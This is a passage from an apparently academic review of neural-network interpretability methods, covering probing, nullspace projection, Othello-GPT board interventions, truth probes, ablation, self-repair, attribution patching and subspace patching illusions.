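The training sentences used the same word inside a relative clause ("My cousin that liked the book hated movies") and outside one ("My cousin liked the book and hated movies"). All the verbs were in the past tense so that the directions would be unlikely to pick up whether a verb was singular or plural. For the test, the researchers hid the verb and measured the probability BERT gave the wrong form, as a share of its total for "is" and "are".

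If BERT follows English grammar, the "inside" version should cause more errors when the two nouns differ in number, because the verb would then agree with "officers". It should make no difference when both nouns have the same number or when the sentence has no relative clause.

A linear probe could identify the clause boundary with more than 90 per cent accuracy at every layer above the input embeddings, but the intervention had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8 of 12. At layer 7 it raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. The "outside" version lowered the probability of error by at most 2 points, with overlapping error bars, though there was little room for improvement. In sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points at layer 6.

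The controls make this fairly convincing. The other sentences showed no significant change, and altering eight random directions produced only small changes that did not fit the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, so BERT seems to encode the boundary partly in a general form. Similar effects appeared in the middle layers of larger and smaller versions of BERT, except the smallest, which has two layers.

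The experiment is weaker evidence that BERT doesn't use the information in the remaining layers. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that later layers are non-linear and may transform an altered vector in ways their method can't handle. In the early layers, BERT might also recover the boundary from other words, since they altered only the vector at the verb's position.

Harding raises two objections to nullspace projection. It removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. It may also remove information about other properties, because their directions can overlap with the removed ones. Overlap is unavoidable when a network encodes more properties than its activity has dimensions. She considers the flipped version closer to her ideal, but it can still affect more than the target property. When Ravfogel and colleagues raised α to 8,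 errors also rose somewhat in sentences that the clause boundary shouldn't affect.

Later methods for removing a property cause fewer unintended changes to the model's activity. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, which uses a single calculation to prevent every linear classifier from detecting a property while changing the activity as little as possible. Non-linear classifiers may still detect the property.

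### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known interventions of this kind concern the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that a move traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square.

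After the model was trained on 20 million random but legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent.

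They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer. Non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network, but about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained one. The trained network evidently carried information about the board that the untrained one lacked.

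To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the network's activity by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise use unaltered information from earlier and partly undo the change. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

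Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated the experiment with a simpler method in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black's discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for "black" would need a direction that reverses after every move. Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues' linear probes had performed poorly because they were trained to classify discs by colour.

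Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc by adding a single direction to the activity at each layer. They tested the network on 1,000 positions and counted as errors the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed, judging legality by the altered board.

| Change to the board | Errors with no intervention | Errors with the non-linear method | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
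| Flip a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These results come close to meeting Harding's use condition. The network's output changes as the hypothesis predicts, and because the score covers the whole set of legal moves, an edit that badly disturbed the rest of the board would usually score worse. Misrepresentation is harder to test because the test involves repairing mistakes, and this network makes almost none. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would suit the test better because its error rate is 5.17 per cent.

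The board information doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board first and the legal moves afterwards, but from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves late in the game, when the board is nearly full. Yet changing the board information in late positions still altered the network's predicted moves as intended, with an average of 0.112 errors, so that information is causally relevant there too. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

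Hazineh and colleagues, whose 2023 study Millière and Buckner discuss, found that deeper Othello networks use the board information in their middle layers but shallow ones do not. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and finding very similar board features across models. They call this considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the board. It is stronger evidence that more kinds of model encode the board, but not that they use it.

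In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on Othello moves and trained it further to output the board. The boards it produced were often wrong, but they tended to allow the same next moves as the true board. The network may therefore have learned mainly the distinctions that matter for choosing a legal move. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' interventions, which measured only legal moves, but it counts against the claim that the network has a model of the board that it can apply to any task.

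### Probes for truth

With Othello, researchers at least know exactly what the board looks like. It is much harder to establish that a probe has found a language model's representation of truth, which some researchers hope to use for detecting lies. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier in 2023 on a model's activity for statements labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a direction that assigns them probabilities p and q with a low value of

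(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small if the probe classifies exactly one of the two statements as true, and the second is small if the probe is confident.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), objected to both methods. They trained Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe on ordinary statements and found that it did far worse on simple negations of them. A probe that tracked truth should also have worked on the negations. Burns and colleagues' method produced probes that scored well on the formula but separated true statements from false ones poorly.

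Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is that many properties besides truth satisfy the formula. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.95 and its negation 0.05. It would score equally well if the direction tracked what most people believe or what a reference work would state. Training the probe on labelled statements doesn't remove the difficulty if every true statement in the training set is also widely believed. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of the truth might help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

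Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark partly answered this question in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They subtracted a model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones and treated the difference as a direction. They then gave LLaMA models a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a new one to label. Adding the direction while a model processed a false statement made it more likely to answer "TRUE", and subtracting it had the opposite effect on true statements. The directions carried over between subjects, so one learned from statements about cities also affected statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Directions learned from statements together with their negations worked better.

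They also found that probes with similar accuracy could have quite different causal effects. Directions calculated as a difference of averages changed the model's answers more than directions from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe. Someone choosing between the two by accuracy alone could easily have picked the one with the smaller effect.

The interventions are good evidence that the models use the direction when labelling statements. They are weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because the models' task was to output "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a direction for choosing between these labels would have much the same effect. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from common belief.

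*Truth is Universal* (2024), by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, later offered an explanation for the failure on negations. It reported one direction that separates true from false statements generally and another whose meaning reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two. Also in 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a representation of belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. Settling whether a direction tracks truth or common opinion requires statements on which the two diverge, such as popular misconceptions that the model has the information to reject. If the direction still separates true from false statements there, and shifting the model's activations along it changes what the model goes on to assert in ordinary text, it becomes much less plausible that the direction represents common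 opinion.

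## Judging localisation claims from ablation and patching

Most localisation studies use a less precise intervention than flipping one disc on Othello-GPT's internal board. The researcher ablates or patches a whole head or layer and measures the effect on the model's answer. If the answer changes, it depended on that component's activity, at least for those prompts and compared with whatever replaced that activity. This doesn't show that the component produces the answer, or that it is the best place to edit the model. The question of where to edit arises with causal tracing, a form of patching that researchers use to locate facts.

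Denoising, which copies clean activity into a corrupted run, shows the gap most clearly. If a researcher copies the entire vector at the last layer and last position, the model always gives the clean answer, because that vector already contains the results of all the earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a less extreme case, an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's clean activity restores the answer, but restoring only the head's has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only this test would locate the behaviour in the neuron and overlook the head. Noising, which copies corrupted activity into a clean run, would reveal both.

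### When other components compensate

Noising and ablation mislead when other parts of the model make up for the loss. Suppose a model favours the right answer by a logit difference of 4, of which component A contributes 3 and component C contributes 1. Component B contributes nothing while A is working, but contributes 2 when A is missing. No component compensates when C is missing.

| Components removed | A | B | C | Logit difference |
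|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | – | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | – | 3 |
| A and B | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Removing A lowers the total by only 1, although A contributed 3 directly. Removing C also lowers it by 1, and removing B alone has no effect, so in an ablation study A and C would appear equally important and B irrelevant. Yet removing A and B together lowers the total by 3, while their separate effects add up to only 1.

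Whether A's importance is 3 or 1 depends on what the researcher wants to know. Ablation measures how well the model performs without A, and here it shows a loss of 1. A localisation claim is usually about which parts of the intact model produce its answer, so the contribution of 3 is more relevant to it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct contribution to it. In the example, this is −1 − (−3) = 2. They used up to a million tokens of ordinary training data and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they examined the 2 per cent of tokens to which it contributed most. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model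 families and sizes.

The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. Some heads made large direct contributions that had no clear relation to the effect of ablating them.

Part of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits. This step divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which amplifies everything left in it. If S′ is the new divisor, the logit changes by

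(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This drop is less than half the head's contribution, although no later head or neuron has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, but advise against treating the figure as precise. The distortion is worst when researchers set a head's output to zero, which in one small model sometimes raised the correct logit.

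Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but which neurons these were varied by prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

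Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed this core signal by degrees. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 removes the difference between true and false, and λ = −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. For most of the downstream units they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

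contribution = baseline + γλ

With a baseline of 0.5 and γ = −1.5, a unit contributes −1 in the normal model, 0.5 when the signal is gone and 2 when it is reversed. The unit's contribution rises because it was already opposing the core and the core has been weakened, not because the unit switched on in response to damage. Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to rescaling.

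This is good evidence for standing opposition in one task. But the researchers had selected units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, whereas Rushing and Nanda studied whole heads on ordinary text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, backup heads contributed more and other heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer. Cutting only the direct connections from the ten heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so the backups were probably not just reacting to weaker input from those heads.

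Self-repair may distort the results of circuit studies less than these findings suggest. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error leaves them near the top of the ranking. If a component contributes 10 and the model recovers 70 per cent of that after ablation, the remaining effect of 3 is still easy to see. A study is likely to misclassify only the components near the cut-off.

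### Silenced and lesioned songbirds

Ablation can also make a component seem more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found this in zebra finches, in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They studied Nif, a brain area that sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to time the song. They injected five birds with a drug that temporarily silences Nif. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become as variable and unstructured as the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug just above Nif had no such effect. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that Nif helps to produce the song.

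The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds. When these birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much as before. They had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song by practice.

Recordings from HVC explained the discrepancy. In four birds that had lost most of Nif on one side, HVC activity dropped at once and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and the pattern of HVC activity also recovered. Silencing Nif had disrupted HVC, which could produce the song without Nif once it had adjusted. Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart: temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but destroying it did not.

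Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in singing permissive, because HVC needs normal input from Nif to keep working but gets no essential information about the song from it. A part with an instructive role would supply information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere.

Later songbird studies complicate both halves of the comparison. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), researchers used pulses of light to disturb Nif's connections to HVC in four singing birds and found no measurable change in the song, so a sudden disturbance of this pathway doesn't always disrupt singing. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds whose songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days after researchers muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The songs eventually recovered, but some of the neural activity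 remained abnormal, so recovery after a permanent change doesn't show that the brain has gone back to its old way of working.

Ablating a transformer resembles silencing Nif more than destroying it. The weights stay fixed, so later layers can't adjust to an input that training may never have prepared them for. When the logit falls by more than the ablated head contributed directly, Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. But the logit would fall in the same way if later heads needed the information the ablated head supplied, so the size of the drop doesn't show whether "breakage" is the right word. Retraining the network after the ablation would be closer to a permanent lesion, but the retrained network might solve the task differently.

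### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a near-identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its roughly 3,500 transistors and built an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

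In the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The transistors implement simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the lesion has broken. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude, as someone who knew nothing about chips might, that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors. The same transistor might also matter for a fourth game that has nothing in common with Donkey Kong.

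The other methods Jonas and Kording tried did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the five they illustrate have no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but not how the chip processes information. For Jonas and Kording, a satisfactory explanation would describe how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, then how adders and registers do this, and how transistors make up the adders. Knowing which parts a function depends on is only a first step towards such an explanation.

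Brown had made a similar point in 2014 with a parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and finds that those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She ends up with a correct map of necessary parts but still doesn't know how a computer works.

Jonas and Kording caution against generalising between brains and processors, and they don't claim that the two are alike. They draw a lesson about method, which is that lesioning the chip would have revealed more if they could have made it repeat a single operation or had known to look for adders.

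### The argument from distributed representation

The microprocessor has adders in definite places. In a brain or a neural network, many units may share each function and each unit may take part in many functions, which would make it even harder to infer functions from lesions.

Suppose two tasks rely on the same ten units, and each unit adds 1 to the logit difference in both. Other influences subtract 9.5 in the first task, leaving a margin of 0.5, and 5 in the second, leaving a margin of 5. If a researcher removes any one unit, the first margin falls to −0.5 and the model fails that task. The second margin falls to 4 and the model still succeeds. By this test, all ten units appear specialised for the first task, although they do the same thing in both. If the researcher studied only the second task, she might conclude that none of the units mattered.

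The specificity score that Barez and colleagues propose would be a perfect 1 here if she calculated it from accuracy, because only one task's accuracy falls. If she calculated it from logit differences, it would be 0.5, because removing a unit reduces the logit difference on every task by the same amount. Using logit differences therefore removes the false appearance of specificity, but the underlying problem remains that no single unit has a function that could be described without reference to the others.

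The history of neuroscience supports this worry. Hu and colleagues recount that researchers first tried to explain object recognition by cells that respond to faces or other specific things, then shifted to the information that many cells carry jointly. In artificial networks too, how selectively a unit responds has turned out to be a poor guide to how much a task depends on it. Millière and Buckner prefer targeted edits to ablation for the same reason. Networks may still localise some functions in single units, since some units clearly matter individually, but a deficit after a lesion is weak evidence that they do.

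### What networks allow that brains do not

Defenders of ablation can reply that interpretability researchers have much better experimental access than neuroscientists. They know every weight and can hold any component fixed while they change another. If a researcher removes A and holds B at 0, the logit difference in the example falls by the full 3. Rushing and Nanda similarly suggest freezing the rescaling step, or patching only the path between two components. Researchers can also rerun the same prompt with everything else identical, so when self-repair varies between tokens, they know the variation comes from the model and not from measurement error or differences between animals.

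But Jonas and Kording had this access too, since their simulated chip was deterministic and they could manipulate every part of it. Access helps only if researchers use it to run more informative experiments. Well-matched prompts improve on the three games because they come closer to isolating a single computation. Combined and graded interventions are also an improvement.

Combined interventions can expose compensation directly. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two brain structures in monkeys that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of ablating each component of a language model, both with a known set of components intact and with that set removed. They then rank the components by how much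 the effect grows. For B in the example, it grows from 0 to 2. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every single-component measure taken in the intact model.

In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40 per cent, so the result depended on removing the right heads. A researcher must therefore already know part of the circuit to use the method. Searching without that knowledge takes a lot of computation, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and a function may have more than one backup.

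Graded interventions help establish how a component compensates. Removing A completely shows only that B's contribution rises from 0 to 2. If a researcher halves A's signal and B contributes 1, B is probably responding in proportion to what is missing. If B still contributes nothing, it behaves more like a switch. Ahmad and colleagues used this reasoning when they fitted their lines to three settings of the signal and tested them on two in between. The predictions were typically off by about 9 per cent of a unit's range.

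### The missing half of mutual manipulability

In ablation, noising and denoising, a researcher changes a component and measures the output, which is only half of Craver's mutual manipulability test. Patching studies usually omit the other half, which is to make the model start or stop performing the task and measure what the component does.

A researcher could record how much a head favours "Mary" over "John" at the end of two prompts: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and "John and Mary went to the store. John bought a bottle of". Both prompts contain the same names, but only the first calls for one of them next. If the head is part of the mechanism for choosing the name, its contribution should be much larger in the first prompt. The contribution of a component that does the same general work in both prompts should change less, even if ablating that component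 ruins the answer.

In the compensation example, A would presumably pass both halves. B would fail both in the intact model, since removing it changes nothing and the task doesn't engage it. That seems right as an account of how the model normally produces its answer, although B belongs in any explanation of how the model compensates for the loss of A. Passing both halves still wouldn't establish that a component supplies the answer. A component with a permissive role could be active during the task and necessary for it but contribute no information about which name to choose.

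### Errors in fast approximations

So far the problems have concerned experiments that researchers actually run. In a large model they often can't afford to patch every component, so they estimate the effects with attribution patching. This method calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the output would change if a component's activity changed very slightly, and multiplies it by the size of the full change:

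estimated effect = gradient × change in activity

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components. The estimated effect of a patch is exact if the output changes linearly with the component's activity, a. If the output is instead a + 3a², the gradient at a = 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of changing a from 0 to 1 is 1, but the actual effect is 4.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error varied from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of actual effects. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The errors came mainly from how later layers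 respond to a patch, so examining the patched component alone did not predict them.

They propose a correction for curvature, which supplies exactly the missing 3 in the example. On one task, the correction cut the error from 7.4 to 0.6 per cent. On another, where the patches were too large for a single correction, it raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, and they had to split the change into five steps to bring the error down to 18 per cent.

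The uncorrected approximation is still useful for drawing up a shortlist of components to patch. In GPT-2 small, it found 95 per cent of the twenty heads that patching ranked highest on the indirect-object task. But researchers who patch only the shortlisted components will miss any that the approximation wrongly left out. Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which compares the curvature term with the original estimate, can flag some of these. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 89 per cent of the components with errors above 50 per cent, but it also flagged many that were fine.

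Zhang and Wang treat the effect of patching each component alone as the correct value, and their correction brings the estimates closer to it. Patching a dormant backup like B alone has zero effect, so even a perfect approximation would leave B off the shortlist.

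## Judging claims about what a component does

Very different operations can produce the same patching effect, even when the effect is measured perfectly. Suppose a model completing the sentence about John and Mary gives "Mary" a logit of 10 and "John" a logit of 6. One head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and another subtracts 2 from the logit of "John", so each widens the gap between the two logits by 2.

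| Head removed | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The head that promotes "Mary" | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| The head that suppresses "John" | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Ablating either head lowers the logit difference by 2 points, so a researcher who records only the difference can't tell the heads apart. She can if she records the two logits separately, but she should also look at a third word, because only differences between logits matter. A head that adds 2 to "Mary" has the same effect as one that subtracts 2 from every other word. If "them" has a logit of 6, removing the promoting head cuts the lead of "Mary" over "them" from 4 to 2, while removing the suppressing head leaves that lead at 4.

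This still leaves several possible roles for the promoting head. It might copy whichever name it attends to, promote women's names, or promote the first name in the sentence. It might also pass on a signal that makes a later head copy "Mary", without writing a name itself. On this one prompt, the intervention could lower the logit of "Mary" by the same 2 points in each case.

### What activates a unit and what the unit does

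In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that knowing which inputs activate a component is much too weak as evidence of its role. Researchers often rely on this evidence, for example when they call a neuron that responds to cats a "cat detector". On his account, part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the input is an instance of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or alter the concept's function in the model's predictions. He examines two popular methods for interpreting image classifiers and finds that neither tests the second condition.

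In feature visualisation, which Freiesleben calls activation maximisation, a researcher adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible, then names what she sees. But the image depends on the starting point and the exact objective. For one neuron, three runs gave images suggestive of cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. People also expect to find human concepts in such images and may overlook textures that the network relies on. Freiesleben's most important objection is that the image contains no information about what later layers do with the neuron's output. To find that out, someone would have to remove the neuron and check whether the network gets worse at recognising cats.

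Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, is more systematic. People first outline concepts such as "wheel" or "grass" in a set of images. The researcher then finds the region of each image where a unit is most active and calculates

score = area in both regions / area in either region

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its overlap score was above 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach that score when they share less than 8 per cent of their area. Even the best examples Freiesleben found scored about 0.3, which equal regions reach when they share just under half their area. In ResNet, the network with the most such units, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, yet up to 37 units matched "airplane". The scores did fall when the researchers rotated the units' activity, so the matches weren't random.

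In a 2018 follow-up study, the same group removed units and measured the effect on performance. Performance on the relevant class fell by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. This is the weakest step in his argument, because units that compensate for one another could matter a great deal together. The small losses do support his main thesis that no single unit stores the concept.

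Freiesleben also cites experiments in which Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained networks so that their units were less selective. Performance sometimes improved, so a network doesn't need units that respond to one class to recognise that class. Freiesleben limits his doubts to single units. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, and he expects generative models to represent concepts better than classifiers do. Tim Räz, another philosopher, finds the evidence from these methods compelling, though he too wants researchers to combine several methods.

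Freiesleben's conditions are best read as a minimum. The second is an ablation test, and a unit could pass both conditions whether it detects ears, suppresses the answer "dog", or merely keeps a later cat detector working.

### The subspace patching problem

Since single units are often poor candidates, many researchers look for directions in a component's activity instead. Patching along a direction seems to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, because it can change the answer only if the two inputs differ along that direction and later layers respond to the change. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts of the activity.

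To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher measures how far the source activity and the base activity each extend along v, and moves the base by the difference:

patched = base + (source · v − base · v) v

In one example, a component has two coordinates. The first encodes the concept as 1 or −1, but later layers don't use it. They use the second, which is always 0. A researcher patches the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2.

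1. The source extends 1/√2 along v, and the base extends −1/√2.
2. The difference is 2/√2 = √2.
3. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1).
4. Adding this to the base gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The diagonal patch sets coordinate two to 1, so the output changes, and it may change exactly as if the concept had changed, even though the component never communicates the concept in normal use. Copying coordinate one alone or the whole component gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged because nothing downstream depends on coordinate one. Copying coordinate two alone replaces 0 with 0. Only the diagonal patch has an effect, because it takes a difference in coordinate one and writes it into coordinate two, where it can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

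Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. According to Kevin Wang and colleagues, some heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal about the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to attend to the other name and copy it. Makelov's team looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger's group. It uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching makes the model behave as if the names were in the source prompt's order. They ran the search in the residual stream after layer 8 and inside that layer's MLP, which seems to contribute little to the task.

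The MLP was a good place to look for misleading patching results because it has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity therefore have no effect on its output. The researchers measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it on average.

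| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

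Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that cannot influence the output. The residual-stream direction's effect remained after a similar removal. The two tests weren't quite the same, though, because every direction in the residual stream is connected to something later in the model. For that direction, the researchers instead removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

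The test prompts used new names, objects, places and templates, so these results don't come from overfitting to particular sentences. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search still found a direction, and its effect was stronger than the original's. A direction that exists whatever the weights are can hardly be evidence of what the MLP learned. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

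They also consider a rival description. In the example, (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Someone could say that the component sends two real signals to coordinate two, 0.5 and −0.5, which always cancel, and that the patch only disturbs one of them. The algebra allows this, but they reasonably judge it unlikely because it would require strong, exactly opposed signals in nearly every intermediate MLP layer, including one with random weights.

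### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search, responded within weeks in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activity usually varies partly along directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct description of what a network represents will often have a disconnected part.

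Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had built to copy its input. For an input x, its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The suspect direction is the diagonal of the first two values. When a researcher patches along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Patching the third value, which carries the signal, also gives 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third value's direction, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the full effect. The direction that carries the signal therefore failed a test meant to detect suspect directions.

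The 20 per cent figure depends on a choice of scale. What remains of the direction has a length of only about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaled to that length, it gives the full output of 5, although according to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss worse. The test still fails, because the suspect direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the good direction does. The test can't separate the two on either scale because this network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part leaves the same line in both cases. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have that limitation, but the example shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test in general.

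Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers on a task that GPT-2 small gets right 91.6 per cent of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything, and report that successful searches in their own work reach about 85 per cent. They distrust the logit measure because it can show a large effect when no answer changes. If a patch lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025, and "John" has the remaining probability in both cases, the logit difference falls by half but the model still answers "Mary".

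Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to a circuit's output, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half the preference, even if the patch doesn't switch the answer. Both points are fair. Researchers who required the patch to switch the answer would have dismissed the MLP direction, but those who relied on logit differences, as many circuit studies do, could easily have reported a discovery.

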